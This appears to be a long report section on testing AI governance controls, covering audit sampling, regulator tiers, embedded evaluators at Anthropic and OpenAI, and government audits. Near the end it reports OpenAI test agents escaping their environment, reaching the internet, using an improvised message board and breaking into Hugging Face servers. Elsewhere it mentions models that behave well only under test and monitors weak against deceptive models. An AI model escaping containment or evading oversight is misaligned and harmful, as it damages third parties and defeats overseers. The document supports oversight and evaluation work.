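The insurer could stop this failure when the policyholder fills in the claim form, when the tool makes its recommendation, when the clerk checks that recommendation, or just before payment. After that, it would have to ask for its money back. COSO suggests that an organisation start even earlier and ask, before it assesses the risks of generative AI, whether simpler software would do the job more reliably.

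The best mechanism depends on why the clerks miss these errors. If they can't tell a door sill from a wheel arch, the insurer should train them or send the claims to someone who has repaired cars. If they know the parts but rush, the insurer should reduce their workload. It could also require policyholders to attach a photograph of every part on the invoice to the claim form, to make mismatches easier to see. The new form would cost little to run, but some people with valid claims might give up, and a dishonest policyholder could photograph another car. The insurer could try the form on a random half of policyholders for two months, and drop it if valid claims fell or the clerks caught no more errors than before.

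### How much effort a failure deserves

COSO uses three factors to decide how much human checking a risk deserves: the effect of an error, the speed of harm and the difficulty of detection. The same factors apply to choosing any control.

A wrong refusal can leave a family with a leaking roof, so the insurer should check refusals carefully before the letters go out, even though the family will probably complain. A wrong payment of €200 does little damage, but policyholders rarely complain about receiving too much, so the insurer should also recheck a sample of payments to find these mistakes.

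Fast checks matter most for changes to the tool itself. A clerk's mistake affects one claim, while a bad line in the system prompt can affect all 200 claims that arrive each day. Suppose such a line causes wrong payments averaging €200 on an extra 5% of claims, or €2,000 a day. If the insurer finds the problem at the next monthly recheck, it could lose about €40,000 over 20 working days. If the nightly test on past claims catches it, the loss is about €2,000. The difference is roughly what the faster check is worth, but it would be a poor guide for wrong refusals, which mainly harm claimants.

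### Sorting AI uses by risk

An organisation with dozens of AI uses can't analyse each one this closely, so it needs a quick way to sort them. US bank regulators have published two approaches.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued SR 26-2, the guidance on model risk from which the insurer borrowed the ideas of materiality and effective challenge. It replaced SR 11-7, issued in 2011. A model's materiality determines how rigorous the oversight should be, and depends on the model's exposure (how much the bank's decisions rely on it) and its purpose. A bank can often measure exposure, for example by the size of the loan portfolio affected, but has to use judgement to assess purpose. A model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally ranks higher than one that does neither.

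Technical complexity is part of a model's inherent risk, which is separate from its materiality. A complicated model that forecasts demand in the staff canteen may well be wrong, but it isn't material, so the bank can oversee it lightly.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents, as well as simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Regulators will not criticise a bank for non-compliance alone but, according to a footnote, they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative AI tools are still subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance.

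Regulators planned to ask banks about their use of generative AI and agents "in the near future", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. That request was still only planned in July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). But regulators were already questioning banks individually. By October they were asking what limits banks put on AI agents and how banks could shut the agents down, according to people quoted in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

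The OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents. Its main principle is that controls could become stronger as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

The framework includes four illustrative tiers, which Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out with examples. The last column adds the nearest equivalents at the insurer:

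| Tier | Typical features | OCC example | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Acts directly and at least partly alone; large impact; hard to reverse | Autonomous payment agent | Automatic payment of small claims |
| 2. High | Acts directly under human monitoring, or carries heavy weight in a decision | AI-assisted underwriting | Recommendations on all other claims |
| 3. Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible; limited sensitive data | Summaries of documents for credit memos | Summaries of repair manuals |
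| 4. Low | Takes no direct action; has no customer or financial data | General questions from employees | Help with spreadsheet formulas |

Automatic payments belong in the top tier. Each is under €300, but the insurer should classify them as a group, and together they are worth about €1.44 million a year.

An organisation that uses tiers can also give itself credit for a human check that doesn't work. The insurer might argue that its recommendations belong in tier 3 because a clerk must approve each one, then reduce its other checks, even if the clerks approve everything without reading it. Crowell & Moring advise banks that rely on human review in a risk assessment to make sure the review isn't just "a nominal click". A safer method is to classify each use as if nobody checked the output, and lower the tier only after measuring how many errors people catch.

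The OCC attaches no fixed controls to the tiers and requires no scoring formula, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. To choose a mechanism, a bank still has to compare those available for each failure.

### What a second reviewer adds

The clerks caught 60% of the planted errors. At that rate, they miss 800 of the tool's 2,000 wrong recommendations a year, but the board allows only 500 wrong decisions. Hiring people to read every claim a second time is an obvious remedy.

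If the second reviewer catches 60% of the 800 errors that the first missed, she finds 480, and 320 remain. If she misses exactly the same errors as the first, the insurer pays her the same salary but she finds none, and all 800 remain.

The lower figure holds only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error. Having the reviewers work separately doesn't ensure this, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of 1,000 easy errors and 30% of 1,000 hard ones, an average of 60%. The first reviewer misses 100 easy errors and 700 hard ones. The second catches only 300 of these 800, because most of them are hard, and leaves 500 errors (10 easy and 490 hard).

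A random recheck of 5% of claims costs much less. It covers 2,500 claims a year, which contain about 40 of the 800 remaining errors. This table assumes that each check takes ten minutes, that the recheck finds every error in its sample, and that nobody overrules a good recommendation:

| Extra check | Extra hours a year | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 800 |
| Random recheck of 5% of claims | About 420 | 760 |
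| Second reviewer, same errors missed | About 8,300 | 800 |
| Second reviewer, hard errors missed more often | About 8,300 | 500 |
| Second reviewer, independent errors | About 8,300 | 320 |

The random recheck corrects very few errors, but it measures the error rate. Forty errors in 2,500 claims is 1.6%, with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 2.1%, or roughly 550 to 1,050 wrong decisions a year. The board can conclude from this that the insurer is over its limit.

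Reading every claim a second time would take nearly five more clerks, so the insurer should first consider giving the existing check more time. In the workload test, clerks caught 76% of planted errors on days with 42 claims and 44% on days with 100. Four clerks handling 100 claims a day could read everything twice and would leave about 630 errors if their mistakes were independent. With a fifth clerk, each could handle no more than 42 claims a day, and together they could read everything once and leave about 480 errors.

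### Human and automated checks

Software can compare every invoice with the price list in seconds, and it applies the same rule to every claim. But a fixed rule finds only the failures that somebody thought to describe. A clerk might notice that a photograph of damage from a January storm shows a garden in summer, though she might also miss it at the end of a long shift.

A new check adds less than the number of errors it catches if people were already catching some of them. Suppose 500 of the tool's 2,000 errors are wrong amounts, and a price-list check catches all of them. If the clerks were already catching 450 of those, the check reduces the number of errors that get through by only 50, from 800 to 750. It may still be worth buying if the clerks can spend the time it saves on the photographs.

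Another AI model could also examine the photographs. COSO calls this multi-model validation, which means comparing the outputs of independent AI models, or comparing a model's output with that of a fixed algorithm. COSO says it can reveal inconsistency, bias and drift (a gradual change in a model's performance), and that AI can make some checks practical at a scale people couldn't manage. This is plausible, but the guidance includes no measurements of how often two models make the same mistake. If both are wrong in the same way, the comparison won't reveal the error, and the insurer may become more confident in a wrong answer.

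The insurer can judge whether an AI checker is independent by looking for the common data, assumptions and methods that SR 26-2 warns about. Two products from different vendors may rely on the same language model or have the same instructions, such as to treat any invoice on headed paper as genuine. The checker may also receive the first tool's summary instead of the original documents. If the first tool reads €1,090 as €1,900 and passes on the wrong figure, even an excellent checker will approve the wrong payment, and so will the simple price-list software if it uses the same figure.

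The insurer can test for shared errors by giving the AI checker the 40 planted claims that the clerks missed. If the checker catches 24 of them (60%), about 320 errors a year would remain. If it catches only ten, about 600 would remain, even if it scored well on the full set of 100. Because 40 claims is a small sample, a result of ten would be consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 14% to 40%. The insurer could use the same test to judge whether a human second reviewer was worth hiring.

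False alarms also cost money. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of the tool's 48,000 good recommendations, the clerks will get 2,400 unnecessary alerts a year. At ten minutes each, these would take 400 hours a year, and the clerks might start to dismiss them unread. The insurer could still find the checker worthwhile, since reading every claim a second time would take 20 times as long.

### Detailed rules or flexible principles

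Once the insurer has chosen its mechanisms, it has to decide how much discretion to leave the people who use them. A detailed rule might require the system owner to switch off automatic payments if more than three in a sample of 100 are wrong, while a flexible principle might require her to respond proportionately to evidence of error.

The best reason for detailed rules is that someone who would lose by acting can't easily reinterpret them. When the reviewer found five wrong payments in June, switching off the payments would have cost the system owner €3,000. Under the principle, the owner could have decided that waiting for July's sample was proportionate, and sincerely believed it. The rule left her nothing to decide, and an auditor could easily tell whether she had followed it.

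Bank supervision shows how much freedom flexible guidance can leave. The OCC's framework mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticised the April guidance for leaving bankers to work out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves. Examiners also have limited power to make banks follow guidance. Since 2 November 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) have allowed them to issue a formal "matter requiring attention" only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for financial risk. Crowell & Moring conclude that departing from the framework isn't enough by itself to justify one.

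The best reason for flexible principles is that rule-writers can't foresee every organisation or technology. SR 26-2 argues that a practice may work at one bank but fail at another that has different risks or uses a similar model for a different purpose. A strict-sounding rule that two people must review every AI-assisted decision could cost the insurer nearly five salaries and still leave 800 errors. Rules can also discourage useful trials. In FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC says institutions may need flexibility to test new technologies, and asks how examiners can distinguish controlled experiments from unsafe adoption.

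Precise categories can also exclude important risks. SR 26-2 leaves out rule-based software, but such software could run a simple payment agent, which the OCC considers potentially riskier than an advanced drafting tool. A bank that applied strict controls only to what SR 26-2 defines as a "model" would overlook that agent.

Neither argument is supported by a comparison of how many failures occur under each approach, but they apply most strongly at different times. The insurer needs judgement when it chooses a mechanism, because the right choice depends on which errors its clerks miss and why, and it needs a rule when someone has to act on a bad result and would rather not. The board could tell staff to match their checks to the possible harm, have the independent reviewer challenge their choices, and then set a numerical limit for each check and the action required when it is exceeded. It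 should revisit each limit when the facts it was based on change. For example, a limit of three wrong payments in 100 may suit claims under €300, but the insurer should set a new one before it starts paying larger claims automatically.

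## How is a mechanism tested for effectiveness?

The last of the insurer's six steps was to decide how to test each mechanism. A full test covers three things. The first is whether the control would prevent or catch the failure if people carried it out as written, which auditors call design effectiveness. The second is whether people do carry it out as written, every time and with the competence it needs, which auditors call operating effectiveness. The third is whether the control reduces harm.

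A control can pass one test of effectiveness and fail another. Each month the independent reviewer rechecks 100 automatic payments, and the system owner must switch the payments off if more than three are wrong. The insurer can test this design by calculating how likely it is to catch a rise in errors. If the tool's error rate rose to 6%, a sample of 100 would contain more than three mistakes about 86% of the time, so the control would probably catch the problem within a month. If the rate rose only to 3%, the chance of finding more than three mistakes would be about 35%.

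If the reviewer goes on leave in August and nobody does the recheck, the design is as good as before, but the control didn't operate. Even if she never misses a month and the system owner always switches the payments off when required, harm won't fall if the clerks who take over the payments make as many mistakes as the tool.

It makes sense for an auditor to test a control's design before sampling its records, because the sampling is wasted effort if the control could never have worked.

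### The auditor's four tests

Auditors test operation by asking, observing, inspecting records and redoing the work. The insurer changes about 600 entries a year in its repair price list. A developer enters each new price, and the system owner compares it with the supplier's catalogue and signs. The internal auditor could test this control in four ways:

| Test | What the auditor does | What it can miss |
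|---|---|---|
| Asking | Asks the system owner how she checks a price and when she last rejected one | She may describe the written procedure instead of what she does |
| Observing | Watches her check ten prices | She may take more care while someone is watching |
| Inspecting records | Looks for a signature and date on 25 past changes | She may have signed without checking |
| Redoing the work | Looks up the same 25 prices in the catalogue as it stood on the day | She may have skipped checks where the price happened to be right |

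Asking the person responsible for a check is the weakest test of whether it happens, but it is often the quickest way to find a flaw in its design. For example, the system owner might mention that she signs for electric cars without checking them because the catalogue has no prices for them, which her signatures alone would not show.

Outside reviewers of AI companies have relied heavily on asking questions and inspecting documents. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR said the nonpublic evidence it received consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. It also had its own earlier measurements of what the models could do. This is a reasonable basis for a first review, but a company that wanted to mislead a reviewer could leave out a document or prepare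 an answer. Misleading a reviewer who reran the company's tests would be harder.

### What 25 clean records prove

Suppose the auditor draws 25 of the 600 price changes at random and finds a signature on every one. The system owner may still have left some of the others unsigned. If she fails to sign a share *p* of the changes, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no unsigned changes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If she misses 5% of them, a sample of 25 will contain no unsigned changes about 28% of the time.

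To find out how bad things could still be, the auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time. She can then say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than that:

| Sampled records, all clean | The true failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same answers for the larger samples. For the price list, 11% would mean almost 70 unsigned changes a year. Whether 25 records are enough therefore depends on how serious a failure would be. They may be plenty for a repair price, but would be far too few for a control that protects the weights of a dangerous AI model.

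The arithmetic holds only if the auditor draws the sample herself, at random, from a complete list. Even then, the sample can miss failures that are clustered together. If the system owner signed nothing in August, when her team's developer made 50 of the changes, a sample of 25 from the whole year would miss all 50 about one time in nine. An auditor who suspects that failures occurred during holidays or backlogs should also select some records from those weeks and report them separately.

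If one of the 25 is unsigned, the upper limit rises from 11% to about 18%. The auditor should find out why it was unsigned. She mustn't dismiss the sample as unlucky and draw another, because with a true failure rate of 5%, three attempts would give her a 62% chance of getting at least one clean sample.

All 25 prices in the auditor's sample have the required signature, but when she looks them up herself, she finds that five are wrong, a failure rate of 20%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 41%, so between 40 and 240 wrong prices may have entered the price list during the year.

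To find out how much checking the system owner did, she still needs the developer's first drafts, which the version history should contain. If six of the 25 drafts were wrong, the owner caught one mistake and let five through. If 20 were wrong, the owner caught 15, and the insurer's bigger problem is the developer. The final error rate and the number of signatures are the same in both cases.

### Indicators and how people game them

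An annual audit leaves long gaps, so organisations also watch indicators, which are figures that should change when a control begins to fail. Some, such as the number of overdue rechecks, give early warning. Others, such as the number of complaints the insurer upholds, are closer to what the insurer cares about but change only after a customer has lost out.

An indicator becomes less reliable once somebody's pay or reputation depends on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the head of claims sets the system owner a target of closing 95% of alerts within an hour. The owner closed 24 of 40 alerts in time in March, before the target was set, and 39 of 40 in April, afterwards. She may have become much faster, or she may be closing alerts before finding the cause.

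The reviewer can check whether the improvement is real by counting how many problems come back within a week. If four came back in March and 17 in April, the improvement is probably false. But once the owner knows about this second count, she can log each returning problem as a new one, and she could find a way to distort a third indicator too. It is better to have someone who gains nothing from the result reopen a few closed alerts each month and redo the investigation. The insurer could also keep some indicators out of all appraisals, so that nobody has a reason to distort them.

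### Drills and simulated attacks

Some duties arise so rarely that there are no records to sample. A drill makes people perform them when nothing is wrong. For example, the reviewer might send an alert saying that automatic payments must stop. The system owner is on holiday, so after an hour the alert passes to her deputy. The deputy tries to switch the payments off and finds that her access expired in June. The head of claims stops them two hours and twenty minutes after the alert was sent.

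In that time the tool would have made about ten payments, so the delay does little harm here. The same delay would be much more serious with an AI agent that acts thousands of times an hour. The useful finding is that the deputy's access had expired. Nobody would have discovered this by reading the procedure or by asking the deputy, because she believed she could use the switch.

A drill has to include switching off the system, or at least a copy of it, because otherwise it tests only whether the right people can be reached. Warning people in advance makes a drill less disruptive, but it then tests only whether they can respond when prepared, not whether they would have noticed the alert.

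In a simulated attack, often called red-teaming, people with permission try to defeat a control. At the insurer, one tester could try to install an unapproved version of the tool, another could submit an altered invoice, and a third could phone a clerk, claim to be the head of claims and ask her to reverse a refusal. The planted claims that measure the clerks' catch rate are a mild form of simulated attack. The partnerships listed in METR's *Featured Research* include a red-teaming exercise in March 2026 against the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company.

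One successful attack proves that the control can fail, but if every attack is unsuccessful, the test shows only that those testers didn't get through with the time and knowledge they had. A report that testers could not bypass a monitor is therefore of little use unless it also includes how long they tried and how much they knew about the monitor.

### Measuring harm

Suppose a larger insurer has 30 branches, and 8% of its refusals are wrong. It decides that a senior clerk must phone the policyholder before any refusal goes out. If every branch starts in April, the same month the vendor releases a better version of the tool, and the rate falls to 3%, a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall came from the phone calls.

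A staggered introduction can. The insurer puts the branches in random order, and ten start phoning in January, ten in April and ten in July. Experienced staff, who don't know which branches are phoning, recheck a random sample of refusals from each group. The share of wrong refusals might look like this:

| Branches that start in | Oct–Dec | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
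| April | 8% | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| July | 8% | 8% | 6% | 3% |

The rate fell by five points in the branches that started in April. It also fell by two points in the branches that hadn't started yet, probably because of the new version, so phoning accounts for about three points. The estimate from the first quarter is the same, since the rate fell by three points in the January branches and didn't change elsewhere. After July there is no group left to compare with, so the insurer has to measure the effect before then.

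To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrong-refusal rates of 3% and 6%, the staff would need to recheck about 750 refusals in each group, and more if the branches differ a lot. Many companies are too small for this or won't wait nine months. Wrong refusals are also only an indirect measure of harm, so the insurer would learn more by also recording how long people waited for money they were owed and how many gave up.

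The method does not work for the disasters that worry people most about advanced AI. Suppose each of ten frontier developers runs a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe each year, and a new control halves that risk. Over ten years, the expected number of catastrophes would be 1 without the control and 0.5 with it. That difference is too small to show whether the control works, and nobody would want to wait for catastrophes to find out. Developers can count lesser events, such as attempts by models to leave a test environment, but for the worst harms they must rely mostly on evidence about the control's design and operation.

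### Internal audit at frontier developers

A developer's board gets most of its evidence about whether a mechanism works from executives. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that this puts directors in a weak position because non-executive directors work part-time and executives may tell them what they want to hear. Internal auditors give directors a second source, since the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of a risk.

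Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's tests of its own models might mislead the board. The developer may not have tested for a dangerous capability. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people building the model often run the tests during development, and they have a reason to play down bad results. And most tests record what a model does but not why, so they would not detect a model that had learned to behave well only during tests.

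Internal auditors could do something about each of these problems. They could question how the company chooses its tests, try to predict later results from earlier ones, and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the findings. With enough technical skill, they could test for deception themselves. They could also commission outsiders to attack the company's security, and give staff a trusted place to report misconduct.

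His most persuasive example concerns safety frameworks. When he wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all committed the companies to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Because a pause would be very expensive, staff had a reason to judge the safeguards good enough and comply only superficially. An auditor who attends the meetings, interviews people and reads the documents has some chance of noticing this.

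Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last two limits are more serious than the first. Capture is likely if the chief executive sets the auditors' budget and pay, so the board should set both. Auditors' lack of expertise is harder to fix. Somebody trained in financial controls can confirm that a test took place but may not know whether it was a good test. An audit team at a frontier developer would therefore need to include AI researchers, whom the company would probably prefer to have building models.

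Schuett found no public sign that frontier developers had an internal audit function, though he notes that they might have one without disclosing it. He also says it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything at OpenAI in 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman after some directors reportedly felt that he had withheld information from them.

### The White House Accord

Six companies have since promised layers of checking that resemble this scheme. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company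 to four layers:

- Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the teams that run them and from the internal and external assessors.

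The board committee is the strongest part of the accord, because outside findings can reach it without going through the executives. But under the accord, both sets of assessors check whether controls "are operating as intended", which tests operating effectiveness rather than design. A company could therefore pass with a monitor that works as designed but is too weak to catch a deceptive model. An assessor could read the request for "robust" controls as a reason to examine the design too, but the accord doesn't require this.

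The accord also leaves out much of what made the clerk's duty usable. It specifies who acts and who receives the reports, but not how often assessments should happen, what standard the assessor should apply, or what evidence the company must hand over. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it creates no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. None of the four layers requires a company to publish what the assessor finds. The signatories say it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

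### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic had also pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and it acted before OpenAI did. By 15 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees had company hardware, office space, and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

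METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains that METR's arrangement is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow studies and can't publish without permission. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

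Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR's researchers may have similar access, but they don't have the same power, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

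An evaluator's independence also depends on its financial ties to the company it assesses. METR takes no payment for its reviews, although companies have given it free access to their models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. That seems right, for the same reason that the insurer's reviewer shouldn't earn a bonus from the savings she reviews.

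OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and ITPro reports that OpenAI presented the work as supporting its commitments under the accord. The arrangements vary a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

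Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce staff were due to start in early December and spend six weeks on a test of design, judging whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and Transluce says the team's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

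Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, since the model that broke into another company's systems in July was still a research model. But the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. If directors read the report and act on it, that may matter more than what the public sees.

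Critics have focused on access to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

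OpenAI is restricting whom the assessors can interview and which records they can inspect. Interviews with people the company has chosen help assessors understand a system, but they are a poor way to find out what the company would prefer not to discuss. The internal messages would help show whether staff follow the procedures.

Time was a bigger constraint in the summer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outsiders who investigated the July attack spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Several months inside the company should allow for more careful work.

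thezvi makes a sharper criticism, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is slightly too strong, because Apollo will examine whether OpenAI could detect a model that was working against it. But no assessor has the job of finding out, for example, whether the Safety Advisory Group received a report before each release that required one. A competent auditor could check that in a few days by listing the releases and asking for the reports.

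Outside reviewers can produce unwelcome findings when they have enough freedom. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating AI research. METR tested the report by reworking its argument, and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The review is good evidence that METR is willing to criticise a company that gives it access. Whether such reviews make anyone safer depends on what the company changes afterwards.

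### What the research reviews measure

Most existing reviews do not rank mechanisms by how much harm each prevents, although such a ranking would help people choose among them. In the master's dissertation *Bridging the Gap*, Lee (2026) reviews 38 studies of how organisations govern AI to find which approaches appear most effective. Lee identifies recurring structures and practices, such as defined roles, impact assessments, documentation and monitoring, and counts how often the studies report each mechanism. Lee concludes that effectiveness depends on context, and that organisations need enforceable accountability and controls that suit their purpose.

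That advice is sensible, and the list is a useful guide to what organisations do. But a mechanism can appear in many studies because it works, because regulators ask for it, or because it is easy to describe in an interview, so a count of mentions doesn't show whether it works. The larger review by Deng and colleagues doesn't show this either, because they found almost no experiments.

Research on internal audit is older and includes more measurement. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with better financial performance, stronger internal controls and more effective fraud prevention. Another study he cites found that internal audits of computer systems can improve information security. Most of these findings are associations. A well-run company may both prevent fraud and pay for good auditors, in which case hiring auditors would help a badly run company less than the association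 suggests. Schuett also found no earlier research on the benefits and limits of internal audit at frontier AI developers.

Better studies could be simple. Ten companies could each stagger the introduction of the same mechanism and publish the number of faults, even if it didn't fall. Their results would be more useful to the next company than another survey of what organisations say they do.

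## What have audits and incidents found when mechanisms were put to use?

Few organisations test a mechanism as carefully as the insurer with 30 branches tested its phone calls. Most public evidence about mechanisms in use comes from government auditors, who examine ordinary agencies, and from companies that publish reports after something has gone wrong. These sources can show who held a duty, what was supposed to make them carry it out, and where that failed, but they don't measure how often a mechanism works.

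### Ethics assessments at the Australian Taxation Office

The Australian National Audit Office chose the Australian Taxation Office for its first audit of how an agency governs AI because the tax office uses technology so extensively. In May 2024 the tax office was using 43 AI models it had built itself, for purposes such as assessing the risk that taxpayers weren't complying with the law. Its data ethics framework required an ethics assessment of its AI models, but by August 2024 it hadn't completed one for 74% of the models in use (*Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office*, 2025).

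The tax office hadn't always made clear who was accountable for a model. Little besides the written framework pushed staff to do the assessments, and nobody effectively monitored whether they followed it. The office also had no clearly defined process for testing and approving models, so a model could launch on schedule without an assessment.

The auditors looked more closely at the 14 models that the office had built and launched since July 2023. Staff had mostly recorded what problem each model should solve and who would do what. They had gaps in managing risks, in assessing ethical, legal, privacy and security questions, and in recording decisions. One would expect this pattern where nothing blocks an incomplete launch, because developers need to know what problem a model should solve before they can build it, but can launch it without a privacy assessment. The auditors found no evidence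 of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 models, though they did find some for models that handle claims for work expenses.

The auditors examined policies, practices and records. The Auditor-General, Caralee McLiesh, wrote that her office was still developing the ability to do more technical audits of AI tools. The auditors could therefore tell much more about whether the tax office's controls existed and operated than about harm, and none of their findings shows that a model treated a taxpayer wrongly.

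*ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on Governance of AI* (2025) reports that the Australian Taxation Office agreed to all seven recommendations, including completing the ethics assessments and defining who is accountable for each model. The office had set up a data and analytics governance committee in September 2024 and made its chief data officer the accountable official for AI in November, before the auditors reported in February 2025. The audit may have prompted these changes, but a government AI policy also took effect in September 2024, and the office made the appointment under that policy.

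The office planned to monitor the performance of all its models by December 2026, 22 months after the audit report. Agreeing to a recommendation takes little effort, so a second count of the missing assessments would be better evidence that the audit worked. The office also said in its reply that it was "proud to be a leading agency of data governance and management". If it was a leader in this area, other Australian agencies may have had similar gaps.

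### Government algorithms in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Court of Audit had to write a standard before it could audit government algorithms, because the government had no set of basic requirements for them. *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) describes how the court developed the standard in 2021 in consultation with many government organisations. The court then applied it to nine algorithms, each the responsibility of the agency using it. Some did simple jobs, such as sending traffic fines to the right address, while others made partly automatic decisions, for instance on housing benefit.

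The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that six of the nine did not meet basic requirements. The auditors used a risk analysis to choose the algorithms, so the result is a poor guide to how many Dutch government algorithms would fail overall. It does show that agencies were relying on algorithms that fell short, and that it took an outside check to establish this.

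The auditors made recommendations to ministers and parliament, but they also warned against simply withdrawing faulty algorithms. An agency that withdraws one still has to find out whether the people who replace it do better. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

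Two years later the auditors found 433 AI systems in central government, and agencies hadn't properly assessed the dangers of about half of them, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The public should have been able to find these systems in the official register of algorithms, but it listed only 5% of them, or about 22. Agencies were still experimenting with 167 of the systems and may not have expected to register those. But even if all 22 registered systems were among the 120 in regular use, the register would have covered fewer than one in five of that group.

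### OpenAI and the warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit security flaws when some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this.

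OpenAI had a duty to keep the agents inside the environment and to stop the test if they got out. It ran the test on its own research systems, so it had no vendor to blame, but it divided the work among several groups of staff. It relied on technical isolation, on alerts from a security monitoring tool, and on responders who could recommend stopping a test. The isolation failed, but people received at least three warnings before the break-in, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026):

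| Date | Warning | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | An internal team | Testing continued |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious activity on the research network | On-call responders | They traced it to the test and the message board, and advised that the test didn't need to stop |
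| 5 July | An alert after agents' activity had crashed a shared service | Incident responders and their leaders | They took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials; testing resumed on 7 July |
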